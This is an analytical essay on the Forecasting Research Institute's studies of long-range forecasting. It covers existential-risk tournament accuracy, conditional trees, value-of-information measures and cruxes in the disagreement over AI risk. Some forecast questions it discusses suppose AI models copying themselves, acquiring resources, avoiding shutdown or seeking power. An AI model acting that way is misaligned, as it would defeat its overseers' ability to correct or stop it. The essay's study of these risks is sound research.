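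The experts who signed up are also not a representative sample of their fields, as FRI warns in its working paper. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, members of a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The expert median is therefore a weak guide to what experts in those fields believe, and predicting it accurately partly requires knowing which experts signed up.

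The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, released two evaluations of the working paper in 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The evaluators wanted more statistical measures and more formal inference. After the journal version appeared, The Unjournal asked the AI model Claude to compare it with the earlier draft. Claude judged that some changes might reflect the evaluators' comments, but the authors had not adopted several of the larger suggestions. The Unjournal acknowledged that the evaluators or Claude might be mistaken and invited the authors to respond.

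### The first 38 answers

FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, out of 172 in the XPT. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. The figures below, from FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, are the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

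| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results aren't independent, because all four depended on AI models improving faster than people expected. If they were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. The evidence is probably closer to that from a single question, on which the experts gave the true outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

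Superforecasters did better than experts on climate technology, though both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

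Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. This partly supports using a group median as the target in reciprocal scoring, although the groups' medians were badly wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture.

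FRI also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This counts somewhat against the idea that participants with good intersubjective scores gave low risk estimates because they were better forecasters in general, since we would then expect more accurate participants to give lower estimates too. But 38 questions measure individual skill imprecisely, which pushes any correlation toward zero, and the two camps gave similar answers to many short-range questions.

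A more direct test would compare each person's intersubjective accuracy with their accuracy on the resolved questions. FRI's summary of the results doesn't include this comparison. It would be most useful among people with similar risk estimates. They would gain or lose about equally from assuming that others agree with them, so any remaining difference in how well they predict others would be better evidence of skill.

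### Should superforecasters be the target on AI questions?

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did and also expected companies to spend less on it. Their median forecast for the cost of training the most expensive AI model by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, seems to have cost about $60 million to train, though that estimate is rough.

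If superforecasters' forecasts are the target, such errors directly affect everyone's scores. For example, superforecasters gave 2.3% on the Mathematical Olympiad question. Suppose two people's honest forecasts were 2% and 40%.

| Honest forecast | Squared distance from superforecasters | Brier score after the gold medal |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00001 | 0.96 |
| 40% | 0.14 | 0.36 |

Lower is better in both columns, so the two scores rank these people in opposite orders. Under the 2021 version of reciprocal scoring, the second person would score best by reporting about 2% if she knew what superforecasters thought. The XPT's version lets her report her honest forecast of 40% and separately predict 2% for the superforecasters, but it doesn't help an organiser find out that her forecast was better.

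These misses concern the speed of AI progress, and someone can be wrong about that but right that AI is unlikely to kill everyone. Many XPT participants gave practical reasons for doubting that AI could kill everyone, such as the difficulty of reaching people in remote places. But the two questions are connected. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median of 1% for human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. FRI defined AGI as AI that can cheaply replace human labour or has a comparably profound effect. The same people had given 0.225% for extinction caused by AI without assuming that AGI arrives by 2070.

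FRI treats this as more than a fourfold increase. But the later question didn't require AI to be the cause, and superforecasters in the tournament also gave 1% for extinction from any cause. Some of the apparent increase may come from the change in wording, so it is hard to say how much their estimates should rise because of faster AI progress.

For AI questions, an organiser would do better to choose the target group by its record on AI than by its general reputation for accuracy. The evidence so far favours including AI experts, or superforecasters who did well on the resolved AI questions. For climate technology questions, the same reasoning would favour superforecasters. A larger test comes in 2030, when the next set of XPT questions resolves. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

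## Can short-range questions stand in for long-range ones?

The answer to a question that resolves soon may be evidence about a long-range outcome, or it may show which forecasters deserve trust. FRI has studied the first possibility mostly on AI risk. The best evidence on the second comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997.

### Early indicators and shadowing

In the 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues propose clusters of early indicators, which are small sets of questions that resolve soon and bear on the same long-range outcome. Their example is a scenario in which rapid progress in AI badly disrupts white-collar work by about 2040. In 2015, experts nominated three early warning signs for it. They looked for signs that correlate strongly with the outcome but weakly with each other, because a second indicator that always moves with the first adds little information. A cluster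 is also less noisy than a single indicator. But Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of indicators still rests on the experts' hunches.

The plan's other track, "shadowing", pairs long-range questions with questions about other people's answers. Karger and colleagues proposed this pairing to test whether intersubjective accuracy fades more slowly. The plan illustrates that hypothesis with two projected curves, but there was no data behind them in March 2022. FRI's two 2024 studies of AI questions measure how far a question's answer would change people's minds, and don't test the hypothesis.

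Even if the hypothesis is right, it may not mean much, because someone who predicts what another team thinks about 2040 is predicting a fact about the present. Her accuracy could hold up well even if neither team knows anything about 2040. The plan also describes a harder test, which is whether intersubjective forecasts made in 2022 predict how the early indicators turn out in 2023 and 2024.

### Building a conditional tree

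Unlike a cluster, a conditional tree shows how its indicators relate to one another, because the forecaster has to give a probability for the long-range outcome on each branch.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) built the trees in *Conditional Trees* through one-hour interviews. The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The interviewee then brainstormed events that were at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee chose the best event, made it more precise, and estimated the extinction risk if it happened. The pair repeated this for two later dates, each time assuming that the earlier events had occurred. FRI staff later turned the rough ideas into questions with exact resolution criteria.

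The probabilities on a tree have to be consistent. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if the event happens and 2% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate of the risk must then be 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. If she had said 0.5% overall, she would have contradicted herself, since the first branch alone contributes 1%. In its later survey, FRI checked for such contradictions and asked people to revise their answers.

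The 2022 plan contrasts a useful tree with a useless one. The first question in the useful tree is whether AI will score above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030. The chance of explosive economic growth by 2045 is 45% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. The risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 ranges from 1% to 20%, depending on the path. The first question in the useless tree is whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series, and everything after that is the same on both branches.

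To compare trees before anything resolves, the plan has a panel of superforecasters estimate the probabilities on each branch. It then calculates an Evidence Ratio for the branching event:

Evidence Ratio = gap between the two branch means / (ε + average spread within the branches)

The spread is the standard deviation of the panel's forecasts, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the panel's mean risk is 12% on one branch and 4% on the other, with spreads of 3% and 1%, the ratio is about 8/2 = 4. For the baseball question, the gap is zero, apart from noise, so the ratio is about 0.

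The ratio is higher for questions that separate the branches and bring the panel closer to agreement within each one, but it doesn't depend on how likely the event is. The question above scores 4 whether the event has a 50% chance or a 0.1% chance, although in the second case we will almost certainly learn little. The plan acknowledges this problem in a footnote. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of nuclear extinction but is very unlikely, while minor naval skirmishes are much more likely but would barely affect that risk. The plan tells teams to look for events between these extremes, but the formula doesn't require them to.

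A trivial question can also have a high ratio if the panel agrees closely enough. If an event would move the panel's mean forecast from 4.0% to 4.1%, with a spread of 0.02 percentage points on each branch, the ratio is about 5 when ε is negligible. That is higher than the ratio for the question that moved the mean from 4% to 12%.

### Value of information

FRI's later measure, value of information, weights each possible change of mind by its probability. It is how much a forecaster expects her score on the long-range question to improve once she learns the answer to the short-range one. FRI usually reports this as a percentage of the improvement she would expect from learning the long-range outcome itself.

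The calculation is easiest to follow with the Brier score. If the forecaster reports her overall risk of 2.8%, her expected score is 0.028 × 0.972 = 0.0272. After learning whether the 10%-likely event happened, she will report 10% if it did and 2% if it didn't, which lowers her expected score to 0.0266. If she knew the long-range outcome, her score would be zero. Learning about the event therefore gives her about 2% of the information she would get from knowing the outcome.

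FRI uses the logarithmic score instead. In symbols, with c for the short-range event and U for the long-range outcome, the measure is

[H(U) − P(c) H(U given c) − P(not c) H(U given not c)] / H(U)

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the forecaster's uncertainty when her probability is p. The same event supplies about 5.5% on this version. The measure also fixes the main problem with the Evidence Ratio. With branches at 12% and 4%, an event with a 50% chance scores about 4%, and one with a 0.1% chance scores about 0.03%.

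All these inputs are the forecaster's own beliefs. If she is wrong about how the event bears on extinction, the question can have a high value of information for her and still mislead her. She may also fail to change her mind as she said she would.

### Questions that could settle the AI disagreement

On many short-range XPT questions, superforecasters and experts gave similar answers, although they disagreed strongly about the risks that those questions were supposed to predict. Morris points out that if both camps expect the same things by 2030, seeing what happens can't show who is right about 2100. (The AI benchmarks were a partial exception, since experts expected faster progress.)

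An invented example shows what a better question would need. A worried forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25%, and a sceptic puts it at 1%. The short-range question is whether AI will show some dangerous ability by 2030.

| | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 60% | 30% | 17.5% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Gap between them | | 24.5 points | 17 points |

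The two sides are now 24 points apart. With a compromise probability of 29% for the event, the expected gap once the outcome is known is about 19 points. But if they agreed on that probability, the expected gap would still be 24 points, because neither side expects its own estimate to rise or fall on average. A good crux is therefore a question on which the two sides make different short-range predictions. FRI measures this difference separately, as "value of discrimination".

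*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes FRI's search for such cruxes in April and May 2023. The study, which is the follow-up Karger mentioned in his interview, brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours, and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks, staff turned about 11 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and the most promising went on to forecasts of about an hour.

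One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5. Sceptics would get the real-world demonstration that they found more persuasive than theory if a group did find this. If none did, the concerned group would be reassured because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing.

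The two groups were mostly uncertain about different things. The most informative questions for the concerned group tended to be about alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Sceptics would learn more from questions about the development of lethal technologies or about AI systems harmfully seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weak cruxes, although they feature heavily in public debate.

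FRI had hoped to find better questions. Its researchers note that if a single question could remove much of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. Participants' longer-range answers also suggest that much of the dispute is about what happens after 2030, so a question that resolves in 2030 can reveal only a small part of it. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their median probabilities of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

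Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited how policymakers and the public had responded to AI, so we can't attribute their shift to the arguments they heard.

### Do interviews produce better questions?

In their 2024 conditional-trees study, McCaslin and colleagues tested whether interviewing experts produces more informative questions than forecasting platforms already offer. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, offering $1,000 for ideas that led to the best questions, and wrote 75 questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical that AI would cause human extinction, gave one-minute forecasts on each. The researchers then put 11 of these questions and two popular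 ones from forecasting platforms into a longer survey, which asked for about 20 minutes' thought on each. They later added two more interview questions and eight more from platforms.

Among questions resolving by about 2030, those from interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the platform questions (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.10). Eleven concerned experts also took a shorter survey, each answering a random selection of the questions. The table shows some of the average scores, as percentages of the information gained by learning whether AI causes extinction by 2100.

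| Question | Origin | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | Interview | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel or the internet, by 2030 | Interview | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers have to disable an expensive AI that seeks power, by 2050 | Interview | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | Interview | 0.37% | 14.71% |
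| A computer passes the Turing test in a well-known bet, around 2030 | Platform | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Machines reach parity with human intelligence | Platform | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The nine-fold advantage comes from seven or eight people whose average estimate of AI extinction risk was about 0.25%, so it may not hold for people who are more worried. The experts rated only two platform questions, but they found the one about human-machine parity more informative than the interview question about power-seeking AI.

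The comparison was also uneven because the researchers picked most of the interview questions from a pool of 75 for looking promising, but picked the platform questions mainly for being popular. Platforms don't try to maximise value of information, so the researchers didn't find the result surprising. A stricter test would put a large pool of platform questions through the same filter. But the filter was unreliable. It initially eliminated the question about large-scale deaths, which ended up with the superforecasters' highest score.

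Individual respondents had a large effect on the averages. The top question for 2030, about AI cutting people off from money and voting, got much of its score from one enthusiastic respondent in each group. Within each group, no difference between individual questions was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

For the experts, short-range questions were poor substitutes for long-range ones. Their 2030 questions supplied 0.63% of the maximum information on average, compared with 5.9% for questions resolving between 2050 and 2070 (p = 0.043). The superforecasters' averages were much closer, at 1.2% and 1.5%, but their two highest-scoring questions describe events that would themselves be disasters. An event close to a catastrophe is strong evidence that the catastrophe is coming, but leaves less time to prevent it.

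Several questions together should be more informative than one, but we can't simply add their scores, because the answers are related. If METR finds that models seek power, those models are probably also good at writing software. The researchers asked the superforecasters to estimate extinction risk under all 16 combinations of answers to four leading questions, which accounts for this but takes much more work.

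### Will people change their minds as they said?

Most of the collaboration's questions resolve in 2030. A "yes" can come sooner, but we can't be sure of a "no" until the deadline. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, from 2030 on, whether forecasters revise their estimates the way they said they would. They also put several of their best questions on two public platforms. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has ten questions and runs until July 2100.

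Until then, the value-of-information figures measure only what people expect to learn. A sceptic may say they would take AI risk more seriously if a model evaded shutdown, then dismiss the test as artificial when one does. Even if exact resolution criteria establish that the event occurred, people can still disagree about what it means for 2100.

Morris proposed a lasting panel of forecasters and question writers to study early warnings over several years. FRI now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to Longterm Wiki, which reproduces FRI's list of research, the panel's surveys are monthly, with published analysis of every question. Repeated surveys could provide the missing evidence if the same experts give long-range forecasts before and after a short-range question resolves. FRI could then compare how the experts changed their forecasts with how they had predicted they would.

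### Does early accuracy last?

FRI asks how far we should trust the sceptics' or the concerned group's estimates for 2100 if that group turns out to be mostly right about AI in 2030. Forecasts from the project behind *Expert Political Judgment* offer some evidence. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Both groups predicted which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also predicted which borders would change.

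The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. "No change" means giving every event a probability of zero.

| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
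| Borders: no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Nuclear specialists were slightly ahead at five years and stayed ahead at 25. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. Border specialists had no advantage at five years or later. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that accuracy seems to decline more slowly for forecasters who do well early on.

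This is encouraging, but it rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period. The forecasts were also cumulative, so the same event could count at several horizons. Pakistan's 1998 tests, for example, fell within all three horizons for forecasts made in 1997. Anyone who gave Pakistan a high probability within five years also had to give it at least as high a probability within 25, so some of the specialists' lead at 25 years is their five-year success counted again.

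The researchers chose outcomes that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. They expect accuracy to fall faster when the rate of change is unstable. That makes the nuclear result a weak guide to AI, where both XPT groups underestimated progress within three years.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists gave lower probabilities than the others for the next 10 and 25 years, and scored better because no such attack occurred. For the next 50 years, the specialists' average was 29% and the others' was 30%; for the next 100 years, to 2097, the averages were 40% and 42%. Even if the specialists' early accuracy reflected real skill, it gives us almost no reason to revise the 100-year estimate, because both groups gave nearly the same one.
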